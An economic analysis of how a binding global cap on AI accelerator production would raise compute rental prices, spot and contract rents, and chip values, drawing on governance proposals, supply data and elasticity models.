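# How far AI accelerator and compute rental prices would rise under a binding global supply cap

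## What a cap on accelerator output would limit, and how computing power is priced

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI requires, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Companies use them to train AI models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Some companies buy the chips, while many others rent them by the hour from firms that own data centres.

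Several proposals for slowing AI would legally limit how many accelerators the world may make in a year. Restricting the supply of something in heavy demand raises its price. How far the price rises, and for how long, depends on how many chips already exist, how readily buyers cut back, and how much the richest buyers can pay. No government has imposed such a limit, so prices in a capped market can only be inferred from today's market, the shortages of 2023 and 2026, and other goods whose output governments or cartels have restricted.

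### Who makes accelerators and who owns them

The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, named after the graphics chips they descend from. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation and the B200 to the later Blackwell generation. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

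That company is TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs. In July, Morgan (2026) reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that AI chips bring in about a third of its revenue. The rest comes from processors for phones, computers and much else, so a cap on accelerators would shift some of TSMC's capacity to other products rather than close its factories. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. This concentration is the main reason anyone thinks a global cap could be enforceable.

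More companies are designing their own chips, though. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reported in August that Anthropic was joining Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google in developing custom chips, reportedly with Samsung as manufacturer. A quota that applied only to Nvidia and TSMC would not cover a chip like that.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), often called hyperscalers, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave own a smaller share, which they rent out.

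Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

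Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's supply at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the leading developers' combined share at probably under half. As long as other users hold half the stock, a rich developer can keep growing under a cap by outbidding them, and the rent it pays depends on the price at which they would give up their chips.

### Renting by the hour

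Computing power is sold by the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. A B200 does far more work in an hour than an H100, so a rental price is hard to interpret without knowing which chip it is for.

An hourly price also means little without the rental terms. The spot price is the price of capacity rented immediately, without a long commitment. Its most common form is the on-demand price, where a provider posts an hourly rate and customers start and stop when they like. Large cloud companies also use "spot" in a narrower sense, for idle capacity that they sell at a discount and can take back at short notice. A contract price is an hourly price fixed for a term, commonly one to five years, and the customer normally pays for the whole term whether or not it uses the chips. The same H100 model can therefore have several prices on the same day. Much computing power has no visible price,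 since Google does not publish a price for what DeepMind uses, and large deals between cloud companies and developers seldom come with a published hourly rate.

Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each, according to a figure given in passing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If an H100 works for four years, or about 35,000 hours, its owner must earn roughly 90 cents an hour to recover the purchase price, and nearer $1.30 if customers rent it only 70 percent of the time. Electricity, networking, the building, interest and profit are extra. The four-year life and the 70 percent are assumptions, and the result is a cost, not a quoted market price.

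In an ordinary market, when rents rise well above the cost of making and running a chip, buying more chips becomes profitable, and the new chips bring rents back down. Under a cap on output, rents could stay far above that cost because nobody would be allowed to make more chips than the cap permits.

### The proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closest to proposing the kind of cap considered here. Its "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures for halting very large training runs, includes production quotas. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip by its density of computing power, its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard benchmark. Under an international agreement, producing countries would divide quotas among their manufacturers. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. If it broke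 the rules, it could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography tools and design software. Inspectors would compare the factory's log of each batch of wafers with its actual output and shipments.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, and the two precedents they cite would lead to quite different prices. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on projected legitimate use. A chip quota on that model would try to cover all approved demand, and prices might hardly move for approved buyers. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, balances output against its members' strategic and economic priorities, and often aims for high prices. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let governments adjust quotas to demand trends and hardware stockpiles, and a quota that rose with demand would have little effect on rental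 prices. The producers they list as examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which leaves out China, where Huawei designs accelerators and SMIC makes them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, takes a different route. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted there has the United States and China lead a coalition that would

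- prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic);
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- restrict research into better AI algorithms;
- forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

The coalition would track new accelerators as they leave the factory so that none escape monitoring, but it would not ration them. An earlier draft treaty from the institute also allows production to continue because of the benefits the chips could bring. Its notes mention a possible ban on all production of new AI chips, equivalent to a cap of zero, as a fallback if governments could neither monitor factories nor stop smuggling. The stated drawback is losing the value those chips would have had in uses other than AI research.

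*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Plan A governs where accelerators go and what their owners may do with them. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments order chip companies to ship only to licensed customers, move existing chips into data centres that both sides can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in step. Chip output keeps growing, though readers sometimes take the scenario for a third proposal to limit chips. It also ties a payment to every citizen to computing power, and the payment climbs from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 "as compute production rises", which is hard to reconcile with a tight cap.

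The AI Futures Project writes of negotiated limits on AI progress and on robot production, but the capability ceiling can limit AI progress without any limit on chips. The one conditional output limit concerns consumer hardware. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Alexander's blog, explains that if production of this hardware seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, governments might need a cap with tradable permits, or redesigned chips that cannot train AI. Plan A as published is not an output cap, but some commentators have argued for a variant that would be one, or close to one, because it would slow AI mainly by heavily restricting the supply of computing power.

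By December 2026 no government had adopted a cap on output, and part of the debate had moved to what AI companies could do without waiting for a treaty. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* asked companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and to limit the share used to make models more capable. They estimated that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They see that year as time for governments to adopt something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

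### Output, stock, training runs and exports

These proposals act on different quantities, and the differences decide what happens to rents.

A cap on annual output limits the flow of new accelerators. The installed stock, meaning all the accelerators in working use, keeps growing as long as new chips outnumber those that fail or retire. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, loses 10 a year and is allowed to make 30. After a year it has 120. A cap on the stock at today's level would hold it at 100 and allow only the 10 replacements, and a ban on production would let it shrink to 90. Scarcity under an output cap therefore builds over time, as the stock falls further behind where it would have been without the cap. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

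Limits on training runs reduce demand for compute without changing the number of chips. Under MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about four times that much compute. Developers would have less use for their largest clusters and would use the chips for inference or rent them out. Rental prices would probably fall at first. Larsen and Dean's limit would also leave the number of chips unchanged, but would move some of them from research to serving customers.

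Export controls change who gets the chips. If a maker can sell the chips barred from one country to buyers elsewhere, world output stays the same, and rental prices rise in the excluded country and fall slightly everywhere else. Export controls act like a global cap only when they cover everyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest quotas for individual buyers, and if every buyer in the world had one, together they would cap total sales.

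The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. A limit on the number of chips would let total computing power keep rising as each generation improves, and it would push designers to make every permitted chip as powerful as possible. A limit weighted by computing power would prevent that growth. Under either limit, makers could still sell large numbers of chips that fall just below any threshold for what counts as an accelerator.

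### When a cap binds

A cap binds when it holds annual output below what manufacturers would otherwise make and sell, which can be well below what buyers want. In 2026, output fell some way short of demand. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found that company leaders consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck. It quoted an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's chips, as saying that TSMC was reaching its limits and would be adding capacity into 2027. If buyers want 150 units and factories can make 100, a cap of 120 has no effect, but a cap of 80 binds and removes 20 units from a market that was already short.

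A loose cap can become tight within months if output would otherwise have grown quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If governments froze annual output at its current level and this trend would otherwise have continued, the freeze would not reduce output at first, but it would hold output to 40 percent of what it would have been without the cap after one year and 16 percent after two. If TSMC's limits slowed uncapped growth to a doubling each year, the figures would be 50 and 25 percent. The freeze would stop binding if demand for AI fell so far that manufacturers no longer wanted to fill their quotas.

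## How a limit on new chips becomes a higher rental price

Renters bid for every working accelerator, old or new, so a cap on output raises rents only by keeping the total stock smaller than it would otherwise be. How much rents rise depends on how quickly that shortfall grows and how buyers respond to it.

### From annual output to installed stock

Write K for the installed stock, F for annual output and δ (delta) for the retirement rate, the share of the stock that fails or leaves service in a year. Then

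K next year = (1 − δ) × K this year + F

A stock of 100 chips that loses 10 percent a year while factories add 30 grows to 120 after one year, 138 after two and about 154 after three. The yearly gain shrinks because a larger stock loses more chips. Growth stops when retirements (δK) equal output (F), so the stock levels off at F/δ, or 300 in this example. After ten years it is still only about 230. If 20 percent of chips retired each year, the stock would level off at 150 and close half the gap to that level in about three years.

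The ceiling therefore depends on the retirement rate as much as on the cap, and the retirement rate is poorly known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public database of accelerator sales, leaves retirements out. According to its documentation, AI hardware generally lasts several years, the exact figure is controversial, and retirements hardly affect a total growing this fast. That simplification is fair for today's market, but under a cap, output stops growing and retirements eventually cancel it out. Retirement rates of 10 to 25 percent a year, equivalent to average lives of ten to four years, cover most of the plausible range.

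A cap would also slow the rate at which owners retire old chips. Owners retire many chips that still work because newer ones make better use of the same electricity and floor space. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, though older chips stay in wide use for other work. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, so a data centre short of power gains by replacing A100s with B200s. If new chips are scarce, the owner has nothing to replace the A100 with. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an A100 costs around 6 cents an hour. Almost any rent would cover that, so the owner would keep the chip until it broke or cost too much to maintain.

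### How much computing power exists and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that accelerators sold by the end of 2025 totalled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install after delivery, so only about 16 million were operating if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. After a cap took effect, the operating stock would therefore keep growing at its old pace for three to six months while data centres installed chips they had already bought.

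The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, as factories added some 13 million H100-equivalents to an opening stock of about 7 million. Two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was therefore less than a year old. A cap on new accelerators would affect rental prices much faster than a ban on building homes would affect rents, because new homes add only a percent or two to the housing stock in a typical year.

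The 2026 figures have to be extrapolated. If the 2.5-fold yearly growth in You's estimate held through December, 2026 output would be about 33 million H100-equivalents and the total delivered about 53 million, some 2.6 times the total a year earlier. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI had counted more than 60 very large sites as of July. They held about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of 44 million. The 2.5-fold trend implies about a quarter less by midyear, but Liang's 12 million includes sites still under construction, so 44 million is probably too high.

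These totals are imprecise. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two, and the database covers only the five largest chip designers. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after incorporating volumes that Amazon had disclosed. That correction lowered the end-2025 total by only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4 percent.

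Suppose governments froze annual output, measured in computing power, at its 2026 level from January 2027, and 20 percent of the stock retired each year. About 42 million of the existing 53 million H100-equivalents would survive the year, and 33 million new ones would bring the stock to 75 million. Without the freeze, output would follow its trend of 2.5-fold annual growth and add about 83 million, bringing the stock to 125 million. The freeze would therefore leave the stock 40 percent below baseline after one year.

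The shortfall depends little on the retirement rate. It is 38 percent at a retirement rate of 10 percent and 41 percent at a rate of 25 percent. It depends more on how fast output would have grown without a cap, and is about 31 percent if output would only have doubled in 2027. That growth rate is hard to forecast. Epoch AI notes that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 before slowing to the present pace, and it sees some signs of a further slowdown. These signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which had no recorded sales by July.

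The retirement rate becomes important later, because it determines where the stock of chips levels off. With 33 million H100-equivalents added each year, the stock would level off at 330 million if a tenth of it retired annually, but at only about 130 million if a quarter did. Both are well above the present stock of 53 million. To make the stock shrink, governments would have to set the annual cap below about 5 million at the lower retirement rate, or 13 million at the higher one, which is 16 to 40 percent of 2026 output. A cap could therefore halve output and still let the world's computing power grow every year, though it would be far less than without the cap.

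### The price rule

Rents rise until buyers want no more GPU-hours than the smaller stock can provide. How far they must rise depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price goes up 1 percent. The simplest assumption is that ε is the same at every price. Demand then has the form

quantity = B × r^(−ε)

where r is the rental price and B measures how much computing power the world wants at a given date. Assume that every working chip finds a renter, with or without the cap. Then

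baseline stock = B × (baseline rent)^(−ε)

capped stock = B × (capped rent)^(−ε)

Dividing one equation by the other removes B, and rearranging gives

capped rent / baseline rent = (baseline stock / capped stock)^(1/ε)

If the stock is 20 percent below baseline, the ratio of baseline to actual stock is 100/80, or 1.25. Rents rise by this ratio raised to the power 1/ε, which is an increase of 25 percent with ε = 1, about 56 percent with ε = 0.5, and about 12 percent with ε = 2. The increase is larger when ε is low because buyers are more reluctant to cut back, so rents must rise further before enough of them give up their chips.

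B drops out only because both equations describe the same date. Demand is changing over time, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price rule compares capped rent with what rent would have been on the same date without a cap, not with today's rent. If the rent on an H100 would have fallen 30 percent over some period without a cap, and a cap raised it 56 percent above that level, a renter would pay only 9 percent more than at the start of the period.

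The elasticity also determines whether the owners of existing chips gain. With ε = 0.5, a stock 20 percent smaller than baseline earns its owners 25 percent more in total, because the higher price more than offsets the smaller quantity. With ε = 1 their total income does not change, and with ε = 2 it falls by about 11 percent. If demand is inelastic, companies that already own many accelerators would have a financial reason to support a cap.

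### A cap on chips and a cap on computing power

The calculations so far treat F as an amount of computing power. A treaty might instead limit the number of chips, which inspectors can count more easily, but that cap would be much looser.

Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If governments froze the number of chips made each year and this trend continued, the computing power of annual output would still grow 1.6-fold a year. If uncapped output would have grown 2.5-fold a year, output after one year would be 64 percent of its uncapped level, compared with 40 percent under a freeze on computing power. After two years, it would be 41 percent, compared with 16 percent. F would keep growing for as long as chips improved, so the stock would not level off at F/δ.

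Even 1.6-fold may be too cautious, judging by recent years. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the five designers' shipments rose 20 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, from about 2.25 million chips to 2.70 million. The computing power of those chips nearly tripled, from 1.36 million to 3.89 million H100-equivalents. The average chip became 2.4 times as powerful, mostly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 and Google and Amazon stopped shipping some of their weakest models. These estimates predate the correction to Trainium2, but lowering its numbers would not change the pattern. Google's TPUs also became more powerful on average in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments through Broadcom rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

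A limit on the number of chips would encourage designers to put even more silicon in each package. Nvidia's B200 already joins two large pieces, and only cost and heat would stop a designer from joining four. Regulators would therefore have to define a chip by its silicon area or its performance, and defining it by performance would effectively limit computing power instead of the number of chips.

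Computing power is also an imperfect unit for a cap. H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second, but a chip's speed at running a model also depends on how fast it can read its memory and exchange data with its neighbours. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold. Under a cap counted in operations per second, designers could keep adding memory and faster connections so that each permitted unit did more work. Memory might also get cheaper, since a cap would leave memory makers with fewer accelerators to supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest definitions based on memory bandwidth or benchmark score, which would partly correct for this.

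### When memory, packaging or electricity sets the limit first

A cap has no effect if something else holds output below it. An accelerator needs three main inputs: a processor from one of the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. Output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest input. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

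High-bandwidth memory and packaging are tighter than processor manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of each in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor output. TSMC could make more AI processors by making fewer for phones, but there is little other packaging work to displace. Memory makers, by contrast, also supply the phone, car and games console industries, and AI demand drove up prices in all three in 2025, Epoch AI notes. Even so, high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the most binding constraint late that year, and an executive at the memory maker Micron called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career.

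These shares do not prove that the industry had run out of packaging or memory. According to Epoch AI's notes on the data, the chance that the tracked companies needed more than the total supply in 2025 was close to zero for packaging and about 5 percent for memory. Other buyers took some of the remainder, and some may have gone unused.

A price estimate has to use as its baseline the number of chips that factories could have made without the cap. Suppose memory makers could supply enough for 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, rather than the 83 million that the trend implies. A cap of 70 million would have no effect. A cap of 50 million would remove 10 million from the market, but an analyst who used the trend as the baseline would think it removed 33 million. With 42 million H100-equivalents surviving from the year before and ε = 0.5, the cap would raise rents by about 23 percent, while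 the analyst would predict 85 percent. Renters would still pay high prices, but much of the increase would come from the memory shortage, which would have occurred without the cap.

Electricity limits how many chips can run, not how many factories can make. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for what Epoch AI estimates were 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 33 million H100-equivalents produced in 2026 would need some 37 gigawatts. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which would reduce the figure to around 26 gigawatts. By the same arithmetic, all the chips running at the end of 2025 needed about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power drawn by AI computing worldwide in the tens of gigawatts as of July 2026, so a single year's chips require new power on a similar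 scale to what AI computing already uses.

If utilities cannot supply enough power for all the new chips, some wait in warehouses, and a modest cap on chip production would at first only reduce the number waiting. Rents would rise once data centres had installed the stored chips. A power shortage also leads owners to replace old chips sooner, because newer ones do more computation per watt. If the cap ended the power shortage, owners would no longer have that reason to replace old chips and would keep them running longer, which would offset some of the lost production.

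Even without a cap, a lack of money could also slow the growth of chip output. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but they cannot increase spending by 70 percent every year for long. The more growth would have slowed without a cap, the less a given cap would raise rental prices.

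### Where the price rule fails

The constant-elasticity rule works best for small shortfalls. For large ones, its results depend almost entirely on the assumption that ε never changes. The table compares the rule with a straight-line demand curve that has the same elasticity, 0.5, at the baseline price. On a straight line, buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises, and above a certain price nobody rents.

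**Capped rent as a multiple of baseline rent**

| Stock below baseline | Constant ε = 0.5 | Constant ε = 1 | Constant ε = 2 | Straight line, ε = 0.5 at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

The straight line and the constant elasticity of 0.5 give similar prices at a 20 percent shortfall but differ almost tenfold at 80 percent. Data from ordinary market conditions can't show which is closer at 80 percent, because no one has seen how buyers respond to prices that high. Shortfalls of about this size are plausible. Two years of the freeze described above would put the stock about 70 percent below the 2.5-fold trend, if the industry could have kept to that trend.

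The figure of 400 is certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. If users spent about that much on computing power in the baseline, a rent 400 times higher on a twentieth of the stock would cost them $20 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of world output. Buyers would run out of money, or of uses worth the price, long before rents rose that far.

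Real buyers, such as a student running experiments, a company serving a chatbot and a frontier developer training its next model, also have different limits on what they will pay. Those who value computing power least give it up first, so the elasticity of demand changes as the price rises. After a deep cut in supply, the rent depends on what the remaining buyers can afford. Elasticity also differs between kinds of chip. An A100 can do some of a B200's inference work but is a poor substitute in a large training run, so rents on the newest chips could rise much more than the average.

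Renting out idle capacity would limit the rise in rents from a small shortage. The simple rule assumes that every chip-hour is in use, but if owners rent out their chips 70 percent of the time and a shortage lets them raise that to 80 percent, they supply 14 percent more hours from the same hardware. A stock 20 percent below baseline then provides only about 9 percent fewer hours. With ε = 0.5, rents would rise about 20 percent, instead of the 56 percent the simple rule gives. Owners can make this gain only once, and large clusters that already run around the clock have few spare hours to add.

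Buyers would also start stockpiling before the cap began. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the large chip designers took about 38 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI links to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls. A treaty under negotiation for a year would give every developer a reason to do the same with finished chips. Rents and chip prices would start to rise before the cap took effect. If factories had any spare capacity, the stock of chips at the start of the cap would also be larger than the trend implies.

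## How the increase would reach spot rents, contracts and chip purchase prices

The same chip rents at several prices, although the price rule treats rent as a single number. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports that in April 2026 large buyers negotiated an average of $3.82 an hour for a B200 that specialist clouds listed at $5.24. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers that spring were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200 capacity from Amazon. A cap would raise all of these rents, at different speeds and by different amounts, and would also raise the price of buying a chip.

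### Who rents for how long

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks rental deals and arranges some of them, divides the market by length of commitment. Its short-term category covers on-demand capacity, spot capacity and contracts under three months. Much of this capacity is left over after providers sign longer contracts, and it suits small companies, researchers and anyone who needs compute only briefly.

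AI start-ups and smaller AI laboratories typically sign contracts of one to three years. One-year contracts also serve companies outside the AI industry and overflow demand from the largest buyers, so SemiAnalysis regards the one-year price as the most sensitive sign of a shortage.

Frontier developers sign most contracts of four to five years. They commonly take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cloud companies like these deals because lenders accept a long contract as security. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) reports that Lambda, a GPU cloud, borrowed $1.0 billion at a fixed 6.78 percent in October 2026, backed by contracts with two creditworthy customers. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the capacity on to an AI developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's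 credit more.

A developer that has agreed to pay $2 an hour until 2030 keeps paying $2 even if a cap raises rents, but only for the chips it already has under contract. Frontier developers have been growing so fast that most of the computing power they want two years from now is not yet under contract, and they would have to pay the new price for it. In early 2026 they were already renting on shorter terms to supplement their large clusters, and they were renewing their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips from returning to the market.

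### Why a small shortfall can double the spot price

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and long contracts cover 80, leaving 20 for spot buyers. A cap holds the stock 10 percent below baseline, at 90 units. The contracts still cover 80, so spot buyers get 10 units instead of 20. If demand has an elasticity of 1, halving the quantity doubles the spot price. If all users had shared the shortfall, the price would have risen only 11 percent.

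Write s for the share of the baseline stock that spot buyers would have had and x for the shortfall, also as a share of the baseline stock. Then

spot rent / baseline rent = (s / (s − x))^(1/ε)

In this example the spot price quadruples if ε is 0.5 and rises 41 percent if ε is 2.

The 80 percent is an assumption, since nobody publishes the true share. The consultancy BCG finds that customers commit to about 92 percent of new data-centre capacity before it is built. Chips that Google or Meta own and use themselves are also off the market, so the share open to spot buyers could be below 20 percent.

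The effect fades as contracts expire, because their holders then face the market price and some cut back. If a third of the contracts expire each year and the shortfall stays at 10 percent, the spot price is 27 percent above baseline after one year, 16 percent after two and 11 percent after three.

Under a tight cap the shortfall would keep growing and could soon exceed the whole spot share, at which point the formula no longer works. New chips would then matter more than the old spot pool. A freeze on output at the 2026 level would leave about 75 million H100-equivalents after a year instead of 125 million. If contracts covered 80 percent of the 42 million that survived from before the freeze, or 34 million, everyone else would bid for 41 million instead of 91 million. With ε = 1 they would pay about 2.2 times the baseline rent, compared with 1.67 times if all users shared the loss. This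 estimate leaves out contracts for data centres not yet built. Suppliers could not honour all of those, and some customers would be left with a legal claim instead of chips.

Subletting would weaken the effect. A company that pays $2 an hour under an old contract can make $2 an hour by renting its chips to someone else for $4, and SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters to do this. In the 100-unit example, if the holders of half the contracted capacity are willing to sublet, the open market shrinks from 60 units to 50 and the price rises 20 percent instead of doubling. If the holders of only a quarter are willing, the market shrinks from 40 units to 30 and the price rises 33 percent.

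Some companies have idle capacity they could sublet. BCG cites an estimate that some corporate GPU clusters are in use only 5 percent of the time. It also finds that customers with spare reserved capacity can usually do little except sell it back to the original provider, though a few marketplaces, such as SF Compute, allow resale. If spot prices doubled, many holders would have a reason to find other ways to sublet. It is therefore more plausible that a 10 percent shortfall would double spot prices for a few months than for several years.

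Spot prices can move quickly. The investor Tunguz reported that one index of B200 spot rents rose 114 percent in six weeks in spring 2026, and estimated that contract prices lag spot prices by about 90 days.

### Queues at posted prices

Posted on-demand prices can stay flat while a shortage develops. Providers usually fix a price and watch how much of their capacity customers rent. They cut the price if chips sit idle and eventually raise it if everything stays full. Until they raise it, new customers find nothing to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers who already had on-demand chips kept them even after prices rose, presumably because they doubted they could get them back, which made the queue longer.

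Idle capacity can absorb part of a rise in demand, as it did for the A100. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September 2026. Providers also listed 13 percent more of them. These figures imply that customers rented about 37 percent more A100 capacity, while the spot price rose only 20 percent. At 90 percent occupancy, little idle capacity remains, so a further increase in demand would have to raise prices or lengthen queues.

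Companies that sell AI services have rationed their customers in a similar way. According to BCG, they responded to shortages with usage limits, delays and slower service while subscription prices stayed the same. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving business customers to per-token pricing, and OpenAI did the same for its coding tool. As more customers pay by the token, AI companies can pass on higher rents sooner, and users have more reason to cut back.

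Some of the increase would appear in contract terms instead of the hourly price. SemiAnalysis found cloud companies asking for longer commitments and larger advance payments, sometimes more than 20 percent of the contract's value, and choosing start dates that suited their inventory. A customer who pays a fifth of a five-year contract in advance is lending the provider money, and rental indexes don't include the cost of that loan.

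Posted prices are a poor measure of what a cap would do. In the first months they could understate the scarcity, because a posted price might rise 20 percent while a buyer willing to pay double still could not rent at that price. They also overstate what large customers pay, because those customers negotiate discounts. In mid-October 2026 an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The results of the price rule are best compared with transaction prices.

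### What a chip is worth

A buyer who rents out a chip should be willing to pay the sum of its future rents, less running costs, with later years discounted because money in hand can earn a return elsewhere. For a chip that works for n years,

V = sum over years t = 1 to n of [8,760 × u × (r_t − c) / (1 + d)^t]

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of them in which someone rents the chip, r_t is the rent in year t, c is the running cost of each rented hour and d is the discount rate.

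Suppose customers rent the chip 85 percent of the time, or 7,446 hours a year, and power, cooling, floor space and staff cost $0.80 an hour. At a rent of $3 the chip earns $2.20 an hour after costs, or about $16,400 a year. Five years of that income, discounted at 12 percent, are worth about $59,000. At $9 it earns $8.20 an hour, and its value rises to about $220,000. The rent triples, but the chip is worth 3.7 times as much because the running costs stay the same.

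The discount rate matters less than the rent. Using Lambda's borrowing rate of 6.78 percent instead of 12 percent would raise the $220,000 to $252,000. But Lambda's debt is secured by customer contracts, and an owner who bears the risk of falling rents would want a higher return. SemiAnalysis puts the return on a typical five-year deal in the teens, so 12 percent is reasonable or slightly low.

The length of the cap matters much more. The table assumes rent is $9 while the cap lasts and returns to $3 as soon as it ends.

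**Value of one chip when the cap takes effect**

| Expected length of cap | Chip works for five years | Chip works for eight years |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $59,000 | $81,000 |
| 1 year | $99,000 | $121,000 |
| 2 years | $135,000 | $157,000 |
| 3 years | $166,000 | $189,000 |
| 5 years | $220,000 | $242,000 |
| 8 years | $220,000 | $303,000 |

Buyers would not know in advance how long the cap would last. If they expected it to last at least a year, with a 30 percent chance each year after that of governments dropping it, a chip with a five-year life would be worth about $155,000. A rumour that one large country was about to withdraw could cut chip prices by tens of thousands of dollars without changing that day's rent of $9.

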